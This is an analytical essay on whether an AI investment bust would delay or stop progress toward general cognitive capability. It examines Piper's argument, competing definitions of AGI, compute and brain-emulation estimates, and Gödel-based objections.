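# Whether AI will reach general cognitive capability in the long run, and what an investment bust would change

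## The claim that a bust would delay AI without stopping it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do mental work that would otherwise take a person, such as writing software or proving a theorem. Many people who build AI, and many who only follow it, expect machines eventually to do every kind of mental work that people do, at least as well as a competent human. This goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI); "general cognitive capability" is a plainer name for it. Building AI is extremely expensive, and many investors doubt that the companies involved will ever earn the money back. Many enthusiasts and a fair number of sceptics therefore think that funding may well dry up, but that this would delay AI rather than stop it.

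The everyday form of the view rests on a comparison with the internet. Investors lost fortunes when internet shares collapsed in 2000, but the internet later did most of what its promoters had promised. Daniel Miessler (2025), in *No, AI Is Not a Bubble*, presents the argument as an exchange. One person calls AI a bubble, a second objects that bubbles are hype that dies, and the first replies, "We still have the internet don't we?" Miessler thinks the argument is weaker than it sounds. His first objection is that people use the word "bubble" without settling what they mean by it.

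US corporate research spending after the dot-com crash supports the everyday version of the claim. Companies spent $202 billion on research and development in 2000. According to Reed Albergotti (2025), in *Bubble or not, there's nothing artificial about the AI boom*, that total dipped only slightly the next year and never again fell below $200 billion. By 2023 it was $735 billion. Albergotti concedes that not all of this was Silicon Valley money, so the total could hide a much deeper cut among internet firms.

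People who expect AI investors to lose heavily often also say that a bust would delay AI without stopping it. The investor Ruchir Sharma argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that AI shares were overvalued and that companies had invested and borrowed too much. But he expected a few survivors to carry the technology forward after the bubble burst, though productivity gains might take decades to appear, according to the Chinese summary in 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026).

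The internet shows that a technology can survive an investment bust, but it is a hand-picked example. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2023) distinguishes technology bubbles that leave something behind from those that do not. The internet example does not help determine which kind AI is, so the claim needs reasons specific to AI.

### Language models, training and compute

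The present boom centres on large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Given some text, a language model calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It adds that piece to the text and repeats the process to produce an answer, a computer program or a proof. The model contains a neural network, which is made up of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of differing strength. Engineers call these strengths weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

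Training sets the network's weights. A computer runs the network on an example, measures how far its guess was from the right answer, adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better, and repeats this an immense number of times. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, distinguishes two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, and often images and sound. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding it when its answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Cal Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, attributes the leaps that made OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 famous to pre-training bigger models on more text.

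Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train and run a model. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Running a finished model also takes compute, and the amount has grown recently because models do better on hard problems when they work through intermediate steps before answering. Compute costs money because it requires chips and electricity. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the computing for one leading training run cost about $500 million, and they expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion.

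### Piper's argument

In the summer of 2024, a fall in technology shares temporarily erased $800 billion in value on a single Monday, and a long-running dispute over AI spending intensified, as Platformer's *Three reasons we're in an AI bubble (and four reasons we're not)* recounts. Kelsey Piper, then a senior writer at Vox, responded there that August with *How AI's booms and busts are a distraction* (Piper, 2024). She thought it plausible that the next very expensive models would fail to solve the problems that could justify billion-dollar training runs. In that case, many ill-conceived start-ups would fold and many investors would lose money. But she expected people to keep improving the models "at a fairly rapid pace", and AI to transform the world anyway, only more slowly.

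Piper saw no reason to think that machines able to reason as well as people, and much faster, are impossible. She argued that such machines would be enormously valuable to whoever had them, and that thousands of people are trying to build them in many different ways. None of this depends on whether a particular company raises its next round of funding at a good price. Her own concern was AI safety, the work of keeping powerful systems from doing serious harm, which she feared the public would drop as soon as the excitement faded. So she told policymakers to keep the fate of today's investors separate from the question of where society is heading.

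Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Machines with general cognitive capability are possible.
2. Present methods, or later ones, can reach it.
3. The incentive to build such machines outlasts any one set of investors.
4. A bust does not erase what people have learned about building them.
5. Nothing stops the effort for good.

If all five premises hold, a bust can change only the date. But the chance that all five hold can be much lower than "inevitable" implies, even if each one is likely. Someone who gives the first premise a 90% chance, and each later one a 90% chance if the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a chance of 0.9^5, or about 59%.

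Piper did not defend her premises equally. For the first, she said only that she saw no reason against it, which is weaker than giving a reason for it. For the second, she cited Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of language models, who tends to tell her that even superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) is possible but will take a new technological paradigm. She also cited Ajeya Cotra, who thinks language models might power such a system roughly as an engine powers a car, with a lot of other machinery around them. The two agree on a striking amount. But the words "or later ones" make the second premise almost impossible to refute, because whenever one method fails there may be another. For the same reason, the premise gives no date. If the missing piece is an idea that nobody has had yet, nobody can say how long it will take to find, with or without a boom.

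Piper is most convincing on the third premise, but she leaves out rivalry between states as a motive. In *What the AI doomsters get wrong*, Wolfgang Munchau (2026) argues that the United States cannot simply abandon AI because of China. A government that fears falling behind does not need a return on its investment, so it might fund AI when shareholders will not.

Munchau also writes that nobody can un-invent AI any more than the nuclear bomb, which bears on the fourth premise. This is true of the AI that exists, but the comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the bomb had already been invented and general cognitive capability is still a goal. Keeping today's knowledge would preserve the progress already made, but how much more is needed would still be unknown. Piper hardly addressed the fifth premise, which is the most sweeping because it has to hold despite wars,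 laws and lost interest as well as bankruptcies.

OpenAI released its long-promised GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, a year after the Vox piece. Michael Hiltzik (2025) called the model a bust in the *Los Angeles Times*, in *Say farewell to AI bubble, prepare for the crash*, and the launch looked very like the disappointment Piper had imagined. Yet use of OpenAI's models rose after the launch, according to the LessWrong post *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, and by December Piper (2025) wrote in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* that AI was not "even slowing down". This is decent evidence that a technology can keep advancing after a badly received product, but it is not evidence about an investment bust, because the spending never stopped.

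### Capability, use, spending and valuation

Discussions of an AI bubble tend to conflate the claim that AI's capabilities are overrated with the claim that AI investments are overpriced, though either could be true without the other. For example, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) says that marketing hype has vastly overrated what current AI can achieve, and that this has created a bubble.

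Four things need separating:

- Capability is what AI systems can do, which researchers measure with tests and trial tasks.
- Use is how many people and firms rely on the systems, and for how much of their work.
- Spending is what companies and governments pay for chips, data centres and research.
- Valuation is what investors think the companies are worth, which for a listed company means its share price.

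Amazon in 2000 shows that a company's valuation can collapse while its customer base grows and the technology it depends on improves. Its founder, Jeff Bezos (2001), wrote in *Jeff Bezos' 2000 letter to shareholders* that the shares had fallen by more than 80% since his previous letter. Over the year 2000, the number of customers rose from 14 million to 20 million and sales from $1.64 billion to $2.76 billion. By Bezos's figures, the bandwidth a dollar could buy was doubling about every nine months and the processing power about every 18.

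Bezos had good reason to pick flattering numbers, and Amazon was one of the companies that survived. In the same letter, he describes what happened to Pets.com, an online pet shop in which Amazon held a large stake. It needed outside money to reach a workable size, and it closed when the capital markets stopped providing it. Valuation and spending are different, but when a company depends on outside funding, a fall in its valuation can reduce its spending within months.

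A crash is a steep fall in the share prices of AI companies and their suppliers. A bust is a large fall in actual spending on AI that lasts a year or more. Either can happen without the other, at least for a while. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November 2026 even as the company reported runaway demand, according to Nathan Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. A bubble is a period in which buyers pay well above what an asset's later earnings will justify, so nobody can be certain of one until those earnings arrive or fail to. An AI winter is a stretch of years in which both funding for AI research and interest in it collapse, as they did in the mid-1970s and again from about 1987.

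### The rival view

Each generation of leading AI models has needed far more compute than the one before, and fast-rising spending has paid for it. A bust would therefore slow AI's progress as well as hurt investors.

This objection is serious and has mainstream support. Bengio and colleagues report that the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. They warn that if revenue disappoints, companies may cut back sharply, which could limit what AI systems can do. Progress would then have to come mainly from better algorithms, which get the same result from less compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists better algorithms, better hardware and larger investment as the three sources of growth. By that account, a bust would directly reduce investment but leave the other two in place.

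This claim may understate the effect of a bust. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build a model on this assumption in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure the length of software tasks an AI system can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled human. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of this task length. They acknowledge that the result leaves out the possibility of AI speeding up its own research without extra compute.

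AI progress and investment also depend on each other. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that OpenAI probably failed to earn back GPT-5's development cost in the four months before a successor replaced it. Such a loss can still make sense, since a better model attracts customers and helps the company raise money for the next one, which may earn far more. But this works only while someone is willing to fund the next model. Amazon in 2001 could count on bandwidth and processing power getting cheaper whatever happened to its shares. AI companies also benefit from cheaper chips, but they have been buying many more of them every year.

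This weakens Piper's argument less than it first seems to, if the question is whether AI will reach general cognitive capability and not when. Even Whitfill and colleagues, who tie progress to compute about as closely as anyone, find that milestones are delayed by years but still reached, although they modelled slower growth in spending and not a collapse. The rival view can conclude that AI will never get there only if spending stays down permanently or so much work remains that nobody will ever pay for it.

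## What would count as general cognitive capability

How much work remains depends on how general cognitive capability is defined, and some of the people who build AI think they have already achieved it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" when the company launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) points out that this was not an official declaration that OpenAI had built AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, went further and said that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

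The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has been loose from the start, and neither of the people who coined it was trying to measure anything. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could take over almost any work that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, when a colleague needed a title for a book.

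### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt at a measurable definition. It defines AGI as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of things it can do and how well it does them.

Hendrycks and colleagues turn this into a number by borrowing from human intelligence testing. Psychologists have spent more than a century studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together, and have used the patterns to group mental abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from the resulting Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, give each one 10 points, and divide those points among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), two for deduction, two for working out what other people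 know or believe, one for planning and one for adapting to unstated rules. People grade the answers by hand, using the best tests they can find, which makes it harder for a developer to raise the score by training on a fixed set of questions.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
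| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Bengio and colleagues call this unevenness "jagged" and note that leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in an image. The most striking score is the zero for storing memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia because the model has to relearn the context in every interaction. Developers get around this by feeding the model long documents and records of earlier work each time. But that takes a lot of computation, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

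The total depends heavily on weighting all ten abilities equally. If memory storage counted for 30% and the weights of the other nine abilities shrank in proportion, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to about 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings are reasonable and that a system could score 90% while remembering nothing, so they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total. In August 2026, their project page still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

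### Levels and profiles

Google DeepMind's scheme, presented in *Levels of AGI* (Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, 2023), grades AI systems by level instead of setting a single threshold. It rates how well a system performs and, separately, whether it is narrow or general. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a narrow Virtuoso. The general systems of around 2024 reached only the lowest level, "Emerging".

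*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adapts the table, and in its version the general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that autonomy has a separate scale, so a system can count as highly capable even if people supervise its every step. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that "narrow or general" is too crude and propose five degrees of generality.

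*From AGI to ASI*, a later paper by DeepMind researchers, uses the Competent level as its threshold for AGI and describes that level as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. It rates current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough".

Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, proposed a way to check this in March 2026. They too list ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking). Testers would give an AI system tasks that its developers had not seen. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the testers would work out what share of the people the system beat on each faculty. A system matches the typical person only if it beats the median on all ten, so, unlike in the Hendrycks total, excellent mathematics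 can't make up for a lack of memory.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools. Burnell and colleagues partly answer this by using a chosen sample of people as the reference point. But the typical school-leaver can't draft a merger contract, so a machine could beat the sample on every faculty and still be unable to do many jobs. The profiles also exist only for imaginary systems so far, because good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are scarce.

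### What the surveys ask

Surveys of AI researchers use stricter definitions, based on work rather than mental faculties. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked about high-level machine intelligence, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

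Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents' forecasts for the two milestones were about 70 years apart, even though the milestones sound nearly identical, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations, or may have become more cautious after first considering particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Whatever the cause, a forecast of "human-level AI" can change by decades when the question is worded differently.

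An earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, run in 2019 and reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), set an easier target. Machines had to "collectively" do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each one, with no limit on cost. OpenAI's 2018 charter is vaguer still. It describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, as 吴 reports in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026).

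| Definition | How much work | Compared with | One system? | Must be cheaper? | Physical work? | Must learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter | Most valuable work | Humans | Unstated | No | Not excluded | Unstated |
| Competent AGI | Most cognitive tasks | Median skilled adult | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AGI Score of 100% | All ten abilities | Well-educated adult | Yes | No | No | Yes |
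| 2019 survey | Over 90% of tasks | Median paid worker | No | No | Not excluded | If the task needs it |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | Human workers | No | Yes | Not excluded | If the task needs it |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Human workers | No | Yes | Yes | If the job needs it |

### Four hard cases

Suppose a system can prove famous theorems but picks the better of two research proposals barely more often than chance. AI has already contributed to such a proof. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). That proof would not raise the system's score on the Hendrycks scale, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and the scale tests nothing beyond calculus.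 Bad judgement about proposals would barely lower its score, since the scale leaves out specialised professional know-how. The system could also be a Competent AGI, which only has to be competent at most tasks. It would not be high-level machine intelligence, because people are paid to assess proposals.

This weakness could matter a great deal for future progress. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" as AI that carries out all AI research without people. Such a system would have to choose which ideas to pursue. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in late November 2026, human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

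A system that does any one-day task as well as a professional but keeps no memory of it can score at most 90% on the Hendrycks scale, and it fails DeepMind's test because it can't build up new skills. Whether it meets the survey definitions depends on how the work is divided. Almost any job looks automatable as a list of one-day tasks, but an accountant in her tenth year with a client knows things that no single day's instructions contain. This may partly explain why researchers expect occupations to be automated so much later than tasks, though that is a guess. Astra has a mild form of the problem. It invents its own notation for unfamiliar environments and discards it when the task ends, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026).

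A collection of specialist systems that jointly covers all existing work would meet the 2019 survey's definition, which includes the word "collectively", and probably the definition of high-level machine intelligence too. Each system would count as narrow under DeepMind's levels. AGI Society also judges Astra separately from other systems. It doesn't credit Astra with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, because a stronger internal model found the solution and Astra only formalised and verified it.

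But the boundary of a system is fairly arbitrary. Burnell and colleagues want testers to assess a whole product, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the parts. A program that sent each request to the right specialist would arguably turn a collection of specialists into one system. The more serious problem is that a fixed collection could not take on work that nobody has built a specialist for, while people move into new occupations all the time.

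Finally, a system might do everything but cost a hundred times the human wage. It would meet the Hendrycks and DeepMind definitions but neither of Grace's. It might soon become cheap enough to meet those too. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gap would close in a little over three years. With hardware gains alone, which the paper estimates at about 1.5 times a year, closing it would take more than eleven years.

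### Whether AI is already there

The best case that AI has already reached general cognitive capability predates Astra. In a February 2026 *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that "by reasonable standards" there are already "artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

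Chen and colleagues start from how people judge one another. We infer a colleague's general intelligence from accumulated evidence, not a definitive test, and we don't change our minds because she lacks one skill, such as singing. A summary by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego sets out three tiers of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that leading language models already meet the lower two, and that the superhuman tier isn't necessary, since hardly any humans reach it. An earlier Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, compared such models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was primitive by later standards but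 already general-purpose.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that this lowers the standard. They say that AGI historically meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high test scores are poor evidence of this because developers train models for the tests. They also argue that very different processes can produce the same output. In one experiment they cite, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgment while the models still gave confident verdicts.

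The argument about inner processes matters little if the question is what work machines can do. A machine that did all of a lawyer's work, including knowing when to hold back, would count regardless of what went on inside it. Misplaced confidence is a better objection because it leads to bad work. Another part of their case has become less convincing. They played down AI's early solutions to open mathematics problems as rapid recombination of known techniques, and noted that some of the problems had stayed open mainly because they were obscure. Obscurity does not explain why the Riemann hypothesis stayed open.

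Their complaints about reliability and human supervision have held up better. On ARC-AGI-3, a test that places a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A few months earlier, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Even so, the test's makers said they did not claim that Astra was AGI. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office work.

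Huxiu adds that Astra could work alone for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate was acceptable, but for only about 70 minutes if the rate had to be 80%. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces Gary Marcus's 2022 definition of AGI, which requires reliability comparable to a human's. Astra would clearly not meet that requirement. Huxiu also reports that an AI running a San Francisco shop lost $62,000 in the first four months, fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave too readily.

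Huxiu also argues that the dispute itself proves AGI hasn't arrived, because a real arrival would end it. This argument is weak, because people who mean different things by "AGI" can keep disagreeing however good the machines get. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) also observes that many of the definitions come from companies with something to sell. Chen and colleagues are probably right by their own standard, which requires roughly the breadth and competence we accept in one person, but Astra's results fall well short of all the mental work people do.

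### The definition used from here on

General cognitive capability, as defined at the start, means doing every kind of mental work people do at least as well as a competent human. "Competent" means able to do that kind of work acceptably for a living, which is a higher bar than the average adult and a lower one than the best specialist. The definition includes learning on the job, because nearly all mental work involves it, but excludes physical work and sets no limit on cost. Several systems may share the work, provided they can also take on new kinds of work without people filling the gaps. The theorem-prover with poor judgement and the one-day worker without a memory therefore fall short, but the system that costs a hundred times the human wage qualifies.

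By Chen and colleagues' standard, AGI already exists, so a bust could affect only how good and how widely used it becomes. Competent AGI would probably arrive before general cognitive capability because its definition allows some failures, but the tasks it still fails at might be the ones that AI research needs.

A bust would matter more under the survey definitions. Full automation of labour also requires capable robots, which take money to develop and build, and both of Grace's definitions require machines to be cheaper than people. Anything that slowed the fall in computing costs could therefore delay those milestones, even if machines were already able to do the work.

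OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Money matters more under this definition than under any other, and Hendrycks and colleagues mention it only to reject it. Brockman now says the term is no longer tied to the two companies' agreement. If the definition had remained in use, a fall in what customers were willing to pay could have delayed AGI without any change in what AI could do.

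## Whether a machine can in principle do everything a human mind can do

People already have general cognitive capability, and the organ that gives it to them weighs about 1.4 kilograms. Most of the case for thinking that a machine could have it too starts from that fact. Piper's argument needs such machines to be possible, and she said only that she saw no reason against it. The brain is a reason for it. The argument has three premises:

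1. A physical organ, the brain, produces human thinking.
2. Computation, or some other device that people can build, can reproduce what the brain does closely enough to match its performance.
3. People can make and run such a device at a bearable cost.

The evidence that the brain produces thinking is about as strong as any in biology. Anaesthetics stop thought, strokes remove particular parts of it, and nobody has found a step in the process that breaks the laws of physics. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that every other organ appears to be a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that obey laws, and he sees no good reason to exempt the brain. He has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he finds little evidence that anything nonphysical shapes behaviour in a way that machines couldn't copy, though he doesn't call the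 matter settled.

The argument doesn't depend on whether the brain is itself a computer, which is a separate dispute. Meteorologists simulate storms without believing that the atmosphere computes. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, a reply concerning the book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), takes a similar line, accepting computational models of neural systems as legitimate science while doubting that the systems literally compute. A simulated storm produces no actual rain, but the product of mental work is information, such as a diagnosis or a proof, and a proof from a simulated mathematician is as good as any other. The computer scientist William Rapaport makes this point in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), arguing that an emulation of something made of information can be the real thing.

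### Copying the brain or repeating evolution

Chalmers gives the most careful version of the argument. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that an emulated brain would be human-level AI. He concludes that such AI will exist within centuries unless something he calls a defeater intervenes. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. He argues that this is possible because a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and a close enough simulation of those processes would emulate any machine.

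This supports the claim that such a machine is possible much better than the claim that one will be built soon. Simulating every molecule in a brain would take an impractical amount of computing, so whether emulation is practical depends on how much detail it can leave out, and nobody knows that yet.

Chalmers also defines "human level" as the intelligence of an average person, which is a lower bar than general cognitive capability as defined here. But anyone able to emulate an average brain could also emulate a lawyer's and a physicist's, and the copies could learn new jobs as their originals did. A varied enough group of emulations would therefore meet the definition.

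Chalmers's other argument starts from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce intelligence much faster, for instance by breeding AI programs through variation and selection. He acknowledges that evolution may have needed a history too complex to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. Luck is the more serious objection. However rare intelligent life is, anyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it arose, so our existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Evolution does show that intelligence can arise from ordinary matter without a designer.

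Chalmers defines defeaters as whatever stops intelligent beings from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems, and he names disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He does not count everything that prevents AI as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion nearly empty. In a footnote, he says that limited resources could count either as bad circumstances that block an existing ability or as a sign that the ability was never there. An investment bust seems to fit the first description if the machine would be affordable in better times, and the second if it would cost more than any society could ever pay.

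### How much computing a brain's work takes

The best-known attempt to estimate the computing power required is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and measured computing power in arithmetic operations per second.

Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how much computing power would match the brain. The first counts the signals that pass between neurons and estimates how many operations a computer would need to reproduce both those signals and the changes involved in learning. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. The second takes a part of the brain whose function computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. The third uses the brain's energy consumption and the physics of computation to set an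 upper limit, and the fourth is based on the amount of communication inside the brain. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%.

Nvidia rates its H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, at about 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one such chip, costing tens of thousands of dollars, has roughly the raw speed of a brain. If matching the brain takes 10^17 operations a second, it would require a hundred chips, costing a few million dollars. If it takes 10^21, a single artificial mind would require a million chips, costing tens of billions of dollars. That would be too expensive to employ as a worker, but it would still meet the definition. If hardware alone improved by a factor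 of about 1.5 a year, the rate estimated in *From AGI to ASI*, the millionfold gap would close in about 34 years.

These comparisons are rough because chips seldom reach their rated speed, and a count of operations leaves out memory and the time spent moving data. But these corrections are much smaller than the uncertainty in Carlsmith's range, so they hardly affect the conclusion. Running a brain-sized computation is probably affordable already, and if it isn't, it is likely to become so.

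Having enough computing power is different from knowing what to run on it. A brain running at 10^15 operations a second performs about 6 × 10^23 operations in 20 years. The largest AI training runs have probably passed 10^26, more than 150 times as many, and would still exceed the brain's total if it ran at 10^17 operations a second. Yet the resulting models can't do all the mental work that a 20-year-old can learn to do. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because a newborn's brain already has a structure shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Still, a shortage of computing power can't easily explain the difference.

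Chalmers thought in 2010 that software was the biggest bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat more than half. He also conceded that pioneers of almost every method had made optimistic predictions, often reasonable at the time, and been disappointed.

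### The state of brain emulation

Copying a brain would avoid the software problem, since the copyist wouldn't need to understand why the original works. But it requires an enormous amount of measurement. Researchers have to record the brain's activity, reconstruct its wiring and build a digital model that behaves the same way. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide are working directly towards this.

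A lack of data is holding back brain emulation. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded the whole brain of any organism at the resolution of single neurons. They think faithful emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of fruit flies, bees and small fish, may be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars or less. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human about a million times as many.

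The cost of mapping a human brain shows how far away copying one is. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, would cost $200 million to $300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years. Having people check the traced connections would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at the same price per neuron, the checking alone would cost about $9 trillion to $26 trillion. Nobody will pay that at today's prices, but software that did most of the checking could cut the cost enormously.

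Researchers in the field also have a record of promising too much. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union later pursued related aims in its Human Brain Project, which had a budget of roughly €1 billion over ten years. Both produced useful tools and data, but several of the original goals proved harder than expected. Critics add that no one has yet convincingly simulated even a worm with only 302 neurons. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* nevertheless reports that scientists now expect human brain emulation to happen eventually, and puts it a few decades away.

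Instead of copying the brain, neuroscientists might try to work out from measurements which of its features matter for which abilities. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, argues that this may run into barriers of complexity, in which case reducing behaviour to brain measures may be impossible. That would be a problem for anyone hoping to work out the right program from a brain scan. It would matter less for emulation, which copies the parts and lets the behaviour follow, and hardly at all for machine learning, which doesn't start from the brain.

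### Gödel's theorem

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Michael Guerzhoy (2026) sorts objections to the possibility of human-level machines by the limit they invoke. A sceptic may hold that no computer could do the task, that a computer could do it only with an impossible amount of time, or that a program for it exists but no system could learn it from a feasible amount of data. Others hold that language models are too simple to represent the solution, or that thinking isn't computation. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments are about learning, even when they sound more sweeping.

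The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (1994) used a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 to argue that no computer can do everything a human mind can. The theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply, if it is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statement about numbers impossible to prove within the system. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can nonetheless see that the statement is true, so human minds outdo any machine. Penrose also proposed that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

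The weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that the Gödel statement is true. She can know this only if she knows that the system is consistent. She may well know that about a small set of axioms, but she would have no way to check it for a program as complicated as a human mind. If she were such a program herself, she couldn't tell that her own Gödel statement was true either. Real people also hold contradictory beliefs, and the theorem puts no limit on an inconsistent reasoner.

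Chalmers has a reply that works even if Penrose is right about the brain. Quantum processes are physical, and people could in principle build a device that uses them. The device might not be a computer in the ordinary sense, but it would still be a machine. This is why the argument from the brain allows for "some other device" besides computation. If such a device were necessary, though, that would be a serious problem for the present industry, all of which builds ordinary computers.

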